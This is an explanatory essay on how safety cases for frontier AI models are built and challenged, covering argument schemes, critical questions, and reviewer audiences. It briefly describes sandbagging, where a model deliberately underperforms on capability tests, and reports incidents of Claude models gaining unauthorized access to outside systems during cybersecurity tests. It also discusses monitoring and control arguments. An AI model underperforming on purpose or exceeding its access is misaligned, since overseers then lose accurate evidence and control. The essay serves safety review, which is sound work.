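# Which arguments about frontier model safety persuade regulators and skeptical experts

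## Safety cases and the people who judge them

A safety case is a document that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades. Since about 2024, AI companies, researchers and governments have tried to adapt the method to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They worry that these models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape their developers' control. A developer that wants to train, use or release a frontier model therefore has to argue that the risk is acceptable, and other people have to judge whether the argument is good enough.

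Safety cases overlap with risk reports and safety frameworks. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks from its models, and may contain a safety case or something close to one. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that states in advance which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that following the framework is not enough to make a safety case. The developer must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that passes the framework's tests poses no unacceptable risk.

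### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. In their example, anyone with a free account can use the model. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and the conditions under which the case holds. For instance, it allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. Once the gains exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

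Nobody has settled what "safe enough" should mean in numbers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a deployment period. If that period is a year, this is ten thousand times the chance allowed in the other example, for harms of roughly similar size.

One published template for AI safety cases contains the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) singles out this claim because the template attaches evidence directly to it, with no argument in between. If the evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking tasks, somebody still has to argue that the tasks are good stand-ins for real attacks, that the testers tried hard enough to bring out whatever ability the model has, that they thought of most of the routes an attacker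 would think of, and that the model will not acquire the missing ability later, while people are using it. Clymer and colleagues list steps of this kind as the standard structure for such arguments. They expect it to be hard to show that testers have matched attackers' ingenuity, since no team is likely to consider every strategy.

Safety engineers usually set out this reasoning in one of two notations. Claims-Argument-Evidence links each claim to its evidence with a stated argument for why the evidence supports it. Goal Structuring Notation is a flow chart that uses stated strategies to break a top claim, or goal, into smaller goals and finally connects these to evidence. "Argument" means the single step from evidence to claim in Claims-Argument-Evidence, but Buhl and colleagues use it for the whole hierarchy of claims in Goal Structuring Notation.

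### From nuclear plants to AI training

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following fixed design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a company could follow the rules without examining the safety of its system as a whole. A safety case requires the company, which knows the system best, to argue that the system is safe. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before licensing a company to build or operate a facility, according to Buhl and colleagues. The defence, aerospace and self-driving car industries later adopted safety cases too.

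Clymer and colleagues were among the first to work out what a safety case for advanced AI might look like, and later work has relied heavily on their four families of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause a given harm. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards such as monitoring would prevent the harm even if the model or its users attempted it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, people rely on credible AI advisers that judge the model safe. (The word "deference" also covers the much more common habit of relying on human experts.) Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four in that order as models became more powerful.

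The same year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, announced a programme of safety case "sketches" for models more advanced than any that existed. It reasoned that capability tests were enough for the time being, because existing models lacked the capabilities to pose the most severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. More capable models would need other arguments, and nobody yet knew how to write those in full. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included some version of a safety case in their plans for high-capability models.

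Safety engineers criticized most of these early proposals for treating the safety case as something a developer writes about a finished model shortly before release. Feakins and colleagues object that in other industries the case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its makers made throughout development, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument. In their view, AI developers had adopted the name and prestige of the safety case but left out much of its method.

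The newest guidelines from a developer partly meet that objection. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful results. Ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case. For now OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behavior appears at each level of capability.

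*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes guidelines that cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model behaved against its developers' intentions. The technical safeguards involve training the model to behave as intended, containing it in secure test environments and monitoring it in real time. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the training supports a trustworthiness argument, while containment and monitoring support a control argument. None of these safeguards supports an inability argument, which suggests that OpenAI no longer expects to base the safety case for its most advanced training runs on what the model cannot do.

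Under OpenAI's published review practices, once a team has written its safety documentation, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The documentation then goes to a group of senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect immediately. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published them, so they are better evidence of what the company thinks a good review should look like than of how its reviews work in practice.

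### Who judges a safety case

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer produces the safety case, a reviewer assesses it and a decision-maker acts on it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. For frontier models, four audiences share the reviewing and deciding, and they differ a good deal in what they can see and what they can do about it.

The developer's own decision-makers see the most evidence and make the most decisions. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The veto in the September 2026 guidelines adds a check inside management. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the company's account of its safeguards from research through internal use to public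 release. All of these people can ask for more tests or for the raw records behind a result, but they also work for, or help to govern, an organization that usually wants to go ahead.

Regulators see what the law requires developers to disclose or what developers choose to share. California and the European Union now place duties on developers of the most capable models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit those duties. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to models that it uses only internally. A regulator relying on it would start examining a model later than the internal reviewers who read the documentation for a training run. Regulators are also short of expertise, which is concentrated in the companies, and some of what a company's engineers know is hard to write down.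 Regulators' legal powers determine what they can decide. Buhl and colleagues describe a range, from receiving safety cases with no power to block a release to using them to judge whether a developer has complied with the law.

Outside technical reviewers often have expertise that a regulator lacks, but they depend on the developer for access. Their published judgments can embarrass a company or inform a regulator, but they do not ordinarily have a vote on whether to release the model. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, a week after the company dismissed them from its safety staff. Wang had helped to lead its safety cases program. The letter asks OpenAI to keep a public promise, made by its chief executive Sam Altman in September, to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.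 The three feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to restrict outside auditors. They are parties to a dispute, and their fears do not establish what OpenAI will do, but the letter illustrates that reviewers who depend on voluntary access can lose it.

The public sees only what the others publish. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders find it hard to check even whether a regulator has reviewed it properly. 卜 reports that under its September guidelines OpenAI is to publish the findings of its investigations into serious incidents, but only after each investigation ends. Members of the public can decide whether to use a product and what to demand of their governments. Businesses that build on frontier models are not much better off. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield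 and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for machines that work alongside people. Such a customer could use a safety case for the underlying model as part of its own, but frontier developers do not currently make their safety cases available.

### Two kinds of skeptic

All of these audiences include skeptical experts, and the word "skeptic" covers two nearly opposite positions. AISI observed in 2024 that researchers disagreed strongly about how likely severe risks from frontier AI were and about whether particular safety methods worked.

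Some skeptics doubt that a model is safe, while others doubt that it is dangerous. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, is in the first group. He resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the far end of this group, and their 2025 book on superhuman AI is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Skeptics in the second group may think that AI performance will level off before severe risks become possible, a view that AISI recorded among the open disagreements, or that the harms in a safety case are too speculative to justify guarding against them.

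Experts who doubt that a model is dangerous and experts who doubt that it is safe can interpret the same evidence differently. If a model fails a test of dangerous capability, the first group takes the result as confirmation, while the second may suspect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. The convention in safety engineering is closer to the second group's view, since a reviewer is supposed to treat a system as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A report that skeptics accepted an argument is therefore ambiguous. An expert who never believed in the danger may sign off on a weak inability argument without being persuaded of anything. Acceptance by people who initially doubted that the model was safe is more informative. An expert can also belong to both groups, for example by worrying about cyberattacks while dismissing the idea that a model might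 escape human control.

### Persuading and justifying

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's standard definition, which AISI quotes, a safety case must provide a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". "Compelling" and "comprehensible" concern the reader, while "valid" concerns the reasoning. An argument persuades when a particular audience accepts its conclusion. It justifies the conclusion when the evidence and reasoning support it strongly enough for the decision at hand, whether or not anyone accepts it.

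A safety case can be sound without being persuasive, and vice versa. Sound reasoning may fail to persuade a regulator who cannot see the confidential test results it depends on. Buhl and colleagues warn that inadequate cases may sometimes pass, because review relies on subjective judgment. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what everyone had already decided. An audience's acceptance is therefore evidence that a case is sound only to the extent that the same audience would have rejected an unsound one.

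Barrett and colleagues think the gap is widening. A good safety case used to be reasonable proof that developers understood their system, because they couldn't write one without that understanding. Developers now work under heavy time pressure, and AI tools can produce documents that look coherent with no human understanding behind them. Barrett and colleagues propose letting others examine the decision-maker's own understanding. The person who approves a deployment would write a short case for the claim "I understand this well enough to decide", backed by tests of whether that person can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The same document would list what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues showed that they could design such tests for their robot maker, but they have not yet given them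 to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests would identify an executive who has merely found a document convincing.

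## How argument schemes and critical questions work

To challenge a safety case, a reader has to know where arguments of its kind tend to fail. Argument schemes and critical questions record that knowledge. An argument scheme is a common pattern of reasoning whose conclusion is accepted until someone raises a good objection. Each scheme has a set of critical questions, and each question covers one way an argument of that pattern can fail. Philosophers developed the schemes and questions for everyday and legal arguments, and safety engineers later adapted them.

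### Presumptive reasoning

In a mathematical proof, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Few arguments in a courtroom or an engineering office are that strong, but people still have to act on them. Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, describe a lawsuit over a fall on a dark stairway, in which the building's owner says that she posted a letter warning that some lights were broken. Courts presume that a letter arrived if the sender addressed, stamped and posted it properly, so the case can move ahead although nobody has proved that this letter arrived. The presumption gives way if the other side produces enough evidence against it. (Legal theorists disagree about how much is enough, which is a matter of standards of proof.)

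The philosopher Douglas Walton collected patterns of presumptive reasoning from the 1980s until his death in 2020. These patterns descend from Aristotle's "topics", according to Walton and Macagno's *A classification system for argumentation schemes* (2015), and the modern lists owe a lot to textbooks that taught students to analyze arguments from newspapers and daily life. Bench-Capon and Atkinson's *Argumentation Schemes* traces Walton's interest to the study of fallacies. Strictly speaking, an appeal to expert opinion is a logical fallacy, yet people often use such appeals properly. Walton concluded that the fault lies in misusing the pattern, not in the pattern itself. Anyone who relies on it must be ready, when challenged, to justify the conclusion further or withdraw it.

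Walton wanted schemes to show what ought to persuade people as well as what does. In *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, Godden and Walton (2007) defend this aim with an argument from the philosopher J. Anthony Blair. Blair argues that someone who accepts the premises, cannot name an exception, and still rejects the conclusion must believe without evidence that an exception exists. R. C. Pinto had objected that many arguments fit a scheme and are still bad, for instance because a premise is false. Godden and Walton reply that the same is true of logically valid forms, which nobody abandons for that reason. In their view, a scheme describes a kind of argument that normally supports its conclusion, and people use the critical questions to find out whether a particular argument does.

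### The argument from expert opinion

Few readers of a safety case can check every test result themselves, so much of what they accept depends on somebody's expertise. Walton's scheme for such arguments has two premises and a conclusion:

- Major premise: E is an expert in a field that includes the claim A.
- Minor premise: E says that A is true.
- Conclusion: It is plausible that A is true.

Six critical questions go with it:

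1. Expertise: How credible is E as an expert?
2. Field: Does E's expertise cover the field that A belongs to?
3. Opinion: What did E actually say that implies A?
4. Trustworthiness: Is E personally reliable?
5. Consistency: Does A agree with what other experts say?
6. Backup evidence: Does E have evidence for the claim?

Walton and Gordon apply the scheme to a medical examiner who testifies that tissue from a crime scene matches a suspect's DNA. A lawyer might first ask whether the examiner is a medical doctor, has specialist training, and has handled many forensic cases. Even filling in the scheme takes some judgment, because the testimony does not name a field. The answer to the field question may depend on whether the field is medicine, forensic medicine or something narrower.

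### Three ways to attack an argument

An opponent can deny a premise, deny the conclusion, or deny that the premises support the conclusion. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) calls these premise defeat, rebuttal and undercutting. It illustrates undercutting with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. If an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. If someone then notices a red lamp shining on it, its appearance stops being a reason, although the object may still be red.

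In the DNA case, a lawyer could deny a premise by showing that the examiner never trained in DNA analysis. The lawyer could rebut the conclusion by presenting a second laboratory's test that found no match, or undercut the argument by showing that the examiner gave an opinion without looking at the test results.

Godden and Walton match the six questions to these targets. The field question challenges the major premise, and the opinion question challenges the minor premise. The expertise, trustworthiness and backup evidence questions all challenge the link, because both premises can be true even if the expert is biased or hasn't looked into the matter. The consistency question challenges both the link and the conclusion, because disagreement from other experts casts doubt on E's reliability and is also direct evidence that A is false. Some of these matches are open to dispute. Walton and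 Gordon, for example, treat the expertise question as a challenge to the premise that E is an expert.

In a safety review, rebutting the claim that a system is safe requires evidence that it is dangerous, while undercutting the argument only requires showing that the developer's evidence does not establish safety. Undercutting the argument is enough to block approval because the developer has to show that the system is safe.

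### Who has to bring the evidence

Suppose a reviewer asks whether an expert is trustworthy but offers no reason for doubt. Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of what should happen next. On the "shifting burden" theory, the question alone suspends the conclusion until the arguer gives a satisfactory answer. On the "backup evidence" theory, the reviewer must support the question with some evidence before the arguer owes a reply.

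Both theories cause problems if they apply to every question. A hostile reviewer can hold up any argument indefinitely if asking a question is always enough, while always requiring evidence from the reviewer means that nobody outside the developer can challenge a premise that only the developer can check.

Carneades, a computer model of argument by Gordon and colleagues, sorts premises into three kinds, each with its own rule for who must support it. The arguer must support an ordinary premise from the start, but an assumption only once somebody questions it. An exception defeats the argument only if the questioner produces evidence for it.

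Walton and Gordon had already sorted the expert-opinion questions along these lines. Anyone who cites an expert assumes that the expert is credible and has evidence, so just asking about either point puts it in doubt. Dishonesty and conflict with other experts are exceptions, so a questioner who alleges either has to produce evidence of bias or say which experts disagree and what they said. The field and opinion questions mostly restate ordinary premises, which the arguer has to support anyway.

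Which premises belong in which group depends on more than logic. Gordon and colleagues point out that courts may place the burden of proof on the side with better access to the evidence, and that the burden can move during a case. In criminal law, a defendant who pleads an exception such as self-defence must produce some evidence for it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that the exception does not apply. There is a good case for a similar rule in safety reviews, where the developer holds most of the records. A reviewer would have to make an exception plausible, and the developer would then have to rule it out.

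Godden and Walton add that the burden depends on how someone asks the question. Pinto had observed that many critical questions are easy to answer. An arguer who is asked about alternatives to a plan can reply that none come to mind and invite the questioner to suggest one. Godden and Walton think this reply restores the presumption, so the questioner must then find an alternative the arguer missed. That may be fair in conversation, but it is too lenient for a safety case. Being unable to think of other hazards is a poor reason to fly an aircraft unless the developer can also show how hard it looked for them.

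### Ten schemes for computer safety

In *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, Yuan and Kelly (2011) adapted Walton's method because they thought engineers had good tools for writing safety arguments but poor ones for challenging them. Notations such as Goal Structuring Notation help developers lay out their reasoning but give critics little help in finding its weak points. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 already required people to keep trying to refute a safety case throughout the system's life. Yuan and Kelly drew ten schemes from the engineering literature, each with its critical questions.

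The argument from hazard avoidance usually comes at the top of a safety case. Its premise is that the developer has addressed all the identified hazards, and its conclusion is that the system is acceptably safe. It has three critical questions: How complete is the list of hazards? How accurate is each entry? Has the developer controlled the hazards adequately?

An accident in Warsaw in 1993 shows why completeness comes first. The designers of the Airbus A320 had made its braking system work only once both wheels were on the ground, because braking in the air would be dangerous. They had not discovered the hazard that this could delay braking after landing. A Lufthansa A320 landed tilted in a crosswind, on one wheel, and the brakes did not work for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire.

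In the argument from diverse forms of evidence, the premise is that several items of evidence each support the same safety claim, and the conclusion is that the claim holds. The only critical question is whether the items are independent. Items that all depend on the same faulty data are not. Yuan and Kelly prefer evidence from methods with different underlying theories, such as running a program and analyzing its code without running it. Evidence from two versions of one method, such as code reviews by a person and by a machine, is less independent.

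The argument from historical data has two premises. The first is that a source shows that an event occurred in the past with probability X. The second is that the event will occur in future with the same probability, which a standard classes as P (for example, "Improbable"). The conclusion is that the potential for the event is P. The scheme has five critical questions, all of which apply to the Nimrod case below.

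The other seven schemes are simpler to set out.

| Scheme | Reasoning | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Functional decomposition | Every safety-related function is safe and no functions interact dangerously, so the system is acceptably safe. | Is the list of functions complete? |
| Probabilistic fault tree analysis | A diagram that traces a hazard to its root causes gives it probability p, so its probability is p. | Does the tree represent the causes accurately? Are the root causes independent? Are their probabilities right? Does historical evidence agree with the result? |
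| Formal verification | A mathematical analysis shows that the system meets its safety specification, so it does. | Did the analysts do the verification properly? |
| Verification testing | Tests show that the system meets its safety specification, so it does. | How rigorous were the tests? Did the testers carry them out properly? |
| Validation testing | Tests under operating conditions show that the system is safe, so it is. | How closely did the conditions match real use? Were the results statistically significant? Did the testers carry them out properly? |
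| Redundancy | The system has duplicate components, so it is reliable. | Is the specification that they share correct? Do their designs differ? |
| Development process | The team used a standard process for an activity, so it did the activity properly. | Does the process suit the situation? Are the developers experienced enough? Were they short of time or money? |

An answer to one of these questions is often another argument with questions of its own, so someone eventually has to decide that the answers are good enough. Yuan and Kelly suggest that a developer could show that its tests were done properly by appealing to the testers' experience. That is an argument from expert opinion, so a reviewer can then ask whether that experience is in the right field and whether other experts would agree.

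### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry that reported in 2009, later said in a speech that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, 2013). BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*).

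Yuan and Kelly reconstruct its treatment of a fuel-leak hazard, H73, as an argument from historical data. In-service data put the past occurrence of leaks between one in ten million and one in a million. The argument applied that range to future leaks and classed it as "Improbable". Yuan and Kelly then answer the scheme's five critical questions about the argument, mostly with criticisms from the inquiry.

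| Critical question | Criticism of the Nimrod argument |
|---|---|
| Source: How credible is the source of the data? | The incident database might not have captured every minor leak. |
| Consistency: Do other sources agree? | Maintenance staff estimated that fuel couplings leaked far more often than the generic data suggested. |
| Qualification: Does the figure justify the label? | Putting numbers on risk is an art, not a science, and cannot replace engineering judgment. |
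| Future: How well does the past represent the future? | An event that has never happened may still happen. |
| Modification: Has anything changed that makes past experience invalid? | Engineers had modified the Nimrod so that it could refuel in flight. |

The criticisms about qualification and the future apply to almost any argument from historical data, so a reviewer could not have used them to identify this hazard in particular as needing attention. The other three concern facts that somebody could have checked before the accident. For example, in the part of the report reproduced as UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, Haddon-Cave criticizes the failure to monitor leak trends between 1998 and 2006.

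The modification question may have been the most important. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the inquiry concluded the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, although a leaking coupling remained a realistic possibility. A better estimate of how often couplings leaked might therefore still have missed the likelier cause. A reviewer would also have needed to ask the hazard avoidance questions, about whether the list of hazards was complete and described each one correctly.

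The record is also more complicated than Yuan and Kelly's reconstruction. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* includes the inquiry's finding that BAE Systems had not properly assessed H73, which it describes as a fire hazard at a hot-air duct, and had left it "Open" and "Unclassified". The company had left 40 percent of all hazards open. So part of the failure was an unfinished argument rather than a bad inference in a finished one. The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, and the inquiry judged that work on its safety case had become a box-ticking exercise, which can happen with a list of critical questions too.

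Yuan and Kelly say that the accident might have been avoided if somebody had asked the critical questions. But they matched the questions to the criticisms after the inquiry had published its findings, so the example illustrates the method without testing it. In a test, reviewers who did not know the outcome would use the questions on a mixture of sound and unsound safety cases. The experimenters would count how many sound arguments the reviewers rejected and how many unsound ones they caught.

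### Objections to schemes and question lists

*An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* (Lumer, 2022) is the most thorough criticism of Walton's approach. The standard catalogue, which Walton published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008, contains 104 schemes by Lumer's count. Of these, 49 have no critical questions, and the rest have up to seven. Lumer thinks that the catalogue probably covers less than 1 percent of the schemes that someone could write in the same style, and that no theory explains why it includes some schemes and not others.

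Lumer also judges 79 of the 104 schemes invalid, meaning that true premises would not guarantee that the conclusion is true, close to the truth or probably true. Eighteen of the 79 need only simple additions, such as a missing premise, but Lumer sees no easy repair for 57 others.

A further objection concerns the role of dialogue in Walton's account, where an argument fails if someone asks a critical question that the arguer cannot answer. Lumer argues that a gullible listener's acceptance does not make a bad argument any better, because its errors exist whether or not anybody asks about them. The same is true of errors in a safety case that a timid reviewer has passed.

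Lumer would turn many presumptive arguments into arguments about probability. For testimony from someone in a position to know, the reader would add the premises that the source is honest, that honest people are right about 95 percent of the time when they speak within their competence, and that the reader has no better information. The reader would then conclude that the claim is 95 percent likely to be true. Walton had rejected this approach because two contradictory sources would make a claim and its opposite both highly probable, which is impossible. Lumer answers that the second source's testimony is new information, so the first calculation no longer applies.

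Lumer's version states how strongly the premises support the conclusion, which Walton's schemes leave vague. But it needs a figure for how often sources of this kind are right. Lumer's 95 percent is only an example, and for a new technology there may be no track record from which to calculate the figure. Lumer accepts that critical questions help readers find the typical weak points of an argument, and a reviewer can use them for that without accepting the rest of Walton's theory.

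Godden and Walton had conceded that the lists of critical questions are incomplete fifteen years before Lumer wrote. They base the questions on a general test that a good argument has acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it, but the questions cover only the common ways of failing that test. An argument fails if the arguer cannot answer a critical question, but it can also fail after the arguer has answered every question on the list. Any verdict is therefore relative to the information available, and new information can overturn it. This reply answers the complaint that the lists are incomplete, but only by giving up any claim that answering every question shows an argument is sound.

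Bench-Capon and Atkinson try to make the lists more systematic. They start from Walton's scheme for practical reasoning, in which someone has a goal, an action would achieve it, and so the person ought to take that action. Walton gave this scheme four critical questions, but Bench-Capon and Atkinson noticed that "goal" was ambiguous. A man who travels to London to see his friend John may want to be in London, to see John, or to keep up the friendship. If John is in Manchester, the trip achieves only the first of these aims, and a phone call might keep up the friendship just as well as a visit.

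Bench-Capon and Atkinson found that "goal" in Walton's scheme was ambiguous, so they rewrote the scheme with separate places for the present circumstances, the action, the circumstances it would produce, the goal and the value the goal serves. They then questioned each part, each connection between parts and each alternative, which produced sixteen questions. They hoped this procedure would yield a complete list, but the list can at best be complete for the parts the scheme names. Someone may still find that one of those parts is also ambiguous.

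## Critical questions for frontier model safety arguments

Nobody seems to have published a set of critical questions for frontier AI safety cases. Among the closest works, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence used in AI safety cases, but to help people build a case rather than challenge one. *TRACE* (2026) uses Walton's schemes and questions to audit AI agents' commitments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, but only for one argument about cyberattacks.

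A reviewer can adapt most of the questions from Walton and from Yuan and Kelly, but has to invent the rest. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) reports that nobody had managed to define what makes a critical question valid, so there is no accepted way to check such a list.

### Six patterns and their questions

Six patterns of reasoning cover most of what developers say in defense of a frontier model.

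| Pattern | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | The model failed certain tests. A model able to cause the harm would have passed them. | The model cannot cause the harm. |
| Earlier models | Earlier models did no serious harm. The new model resembles them. | The new model will do no serious harm. |
| Expert judgment | Experts or staff know the model and its risks. They judge it safe enough. | It is plausible that the model is safe enough. |
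| Analogy | Society manages the risk from human employees, or from another regulated technology, well enough. The model resembles them and is under similar controls. | The risk from the model is acceptable. |
| Right process | The developer followed its safety process. Models that go through the process are normally safe. | The model is safe enough. |
| Little added risk | People can already cause the harm by other means. The model makes it only slightly more likely or more severe. | Releasing the model is acceptable. |

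The next table gives critical questions for each pattern. "New" marks a question with no close counterpart in Walton or in Yuan and Kelly. The last column names the audience with the least access among those that could check an answer. In that column, a "reviewer" is an outsider who has received the relevant records from the developer.

| Pattern | Critical question | Origin | Evidence that would answer it | Who can check |
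|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | Did the testers bring out the model's full ability? | Yuan and Kelly | Records of what they tried; another team's attempt to raise the score | Reviewer |
| | Could the model have held back on purpose? | New | Scores before and after training the model to do its best | Insider |
| | How closely do the tests match real use? | Yuan and Kelly | Trials with people of the relevant skill; events after release | Reviewer |
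| | How long will the result stay valid? | Yuan and Kelly | Test dates, model versions, dates for retesting | Public |
| Earlier models | How hard did anyone look for harm? | Walton | The share of use searched; whether the search finds planted cases | Reviewer |
| | Do other sources agree? | Yuan and Kelly | Incident reports from users, victims and governments | Public |
| | What has changed since the earlier models? | Yuan and Kelly | Comparison of training, abilities and permissions | Insider |
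| | Could the earlier models have done the harm at all? | New | Capability tests of the earlier models | Public |
| Expert judgment | Does their expertise cover this hazard? | Walton | Relevant work; record of past predictions | Public |
| | What exactly did they say was safe? | Walton | The full statement and the question put to them | Public |
| | Do they gain if the model goes ahead? | Walton | Pay, shares and who appointed them | Public |
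| | Do other experts disagree? | Walton | Outside reviews; dissent reports | Reviewer |
| | Did they see the evidence or only a summary? | Walton | A list of what each person read | Insider |
| Analogy | Are the two cases alike in the respects that matter? | Walton | Comparison of access, speed, scale and typical failures | Public |
| | Is the familiar case really safe enough? | Walton | Accident and crime records | Public |
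| | Does an equally close comparison point the other way? | Walton | The history of similar technologies or institutions | Public |
| | Do the controls that make the familiar case safe exist here? | New | Licenses, inspections, legal liability | Regulator |
| Right process | Does the process suit this hazard? | Yuan and Kelly | Known failures that it would have caught | Public |
| | Did staff have enough experience and time? | Yuan and Kelly | Schedules, staffing, private interviews | Insider |
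| | Did everyone follow it? | Yuan and Kelly | Audits and records of exceptions | Reviewer |
| | Has it ever stopped or changed a release? | New | A list of decisions it altered | Reviewer |
| Little added risk | What is the comparison? | New | Trials against people using the best existing tools | Reviewer |
| | Is the existing risk itself acceptable? | New | Estimates of total risk | Public |
| | What do many small additions come to? | New | Estimates from several developers, added together | Regulator |
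| | Would the alternatives exist if this developer held back? | New | Competitors' plans and release dates | Regulator |

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows why it matters how thoroughly a developer has searched for incidents. Before July, the company could have truthfully said it knew of no case in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. That month it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else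 as bad or worse. This wider search is much better evidence than the first that no comparable incidents were missed.

The argument from earlier models has another weakness. If an earlier model was unable to cause a catastrophe, its good record is weak evidence about how a more capable successor would behave. Yuan and Kelly had less reason to consider this because aircraft parts do not become more capable with each generation as AI models do. Anthropic uses this argument regularly. Experience with prior models comes first among the arguments about sabotage in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) and appears again as background evidence in its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

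Arguments from process fail most simply when someone doesn't follow the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted eleven months. Anthropic disclosed it, which counts in the company's favor, but anyone who inferred from the policy that the filters were on during those months would have been wrong.

The analogy with human employees has some merit. Organizations limit what one person can do and watch for abuse, so they can give staff access to money, secrets and dangerous materials without proving that each person is trustworthy. Barrett and colleagues checked their safety argument against the management of human insider risk and against the literature on safety engineering and frontier AI. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaw, and the threat of dismissal or prison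 may not deter a model as it does an employee. Skeptics who want AI labs to run like nuclear plants should answer the same questions about their analogy.

Questions about added risk are all new, and this pattern of argument deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. If five developers each show that their model adds little to the risk from the other four, all five can release their models without anyone having judged the total risk. Each model then becomes part of the existing risk, which makes the next one look harmless by comparison. Goemans and colleagues face a similar problem within a single model. For their example, they assume that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one, and they expect a full safety case to justify this.

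### Questioning a cyber inability argument

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for a developer who wants to argue that a model is unable to create unacceptable cyber risk. It moves from that broad claim to test results in several steps.

The developer first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, it describes specific ways the model might cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technically minded non-expert match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses tasks to stand in for the real attack. The template uses two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, in which the solver must recover a hidden string from a target system. Finally, the developer tests the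 model working alone or with some human help, or measures how much it improves people's performance.

If the model does not lift the non-expert to apprentice level, the developer rules out this route to harm. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest attacks first, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer relies on watching for them after release and responding. Feakins and colleagues criticized the claim about "novel Cyberattack" in this part of the template.

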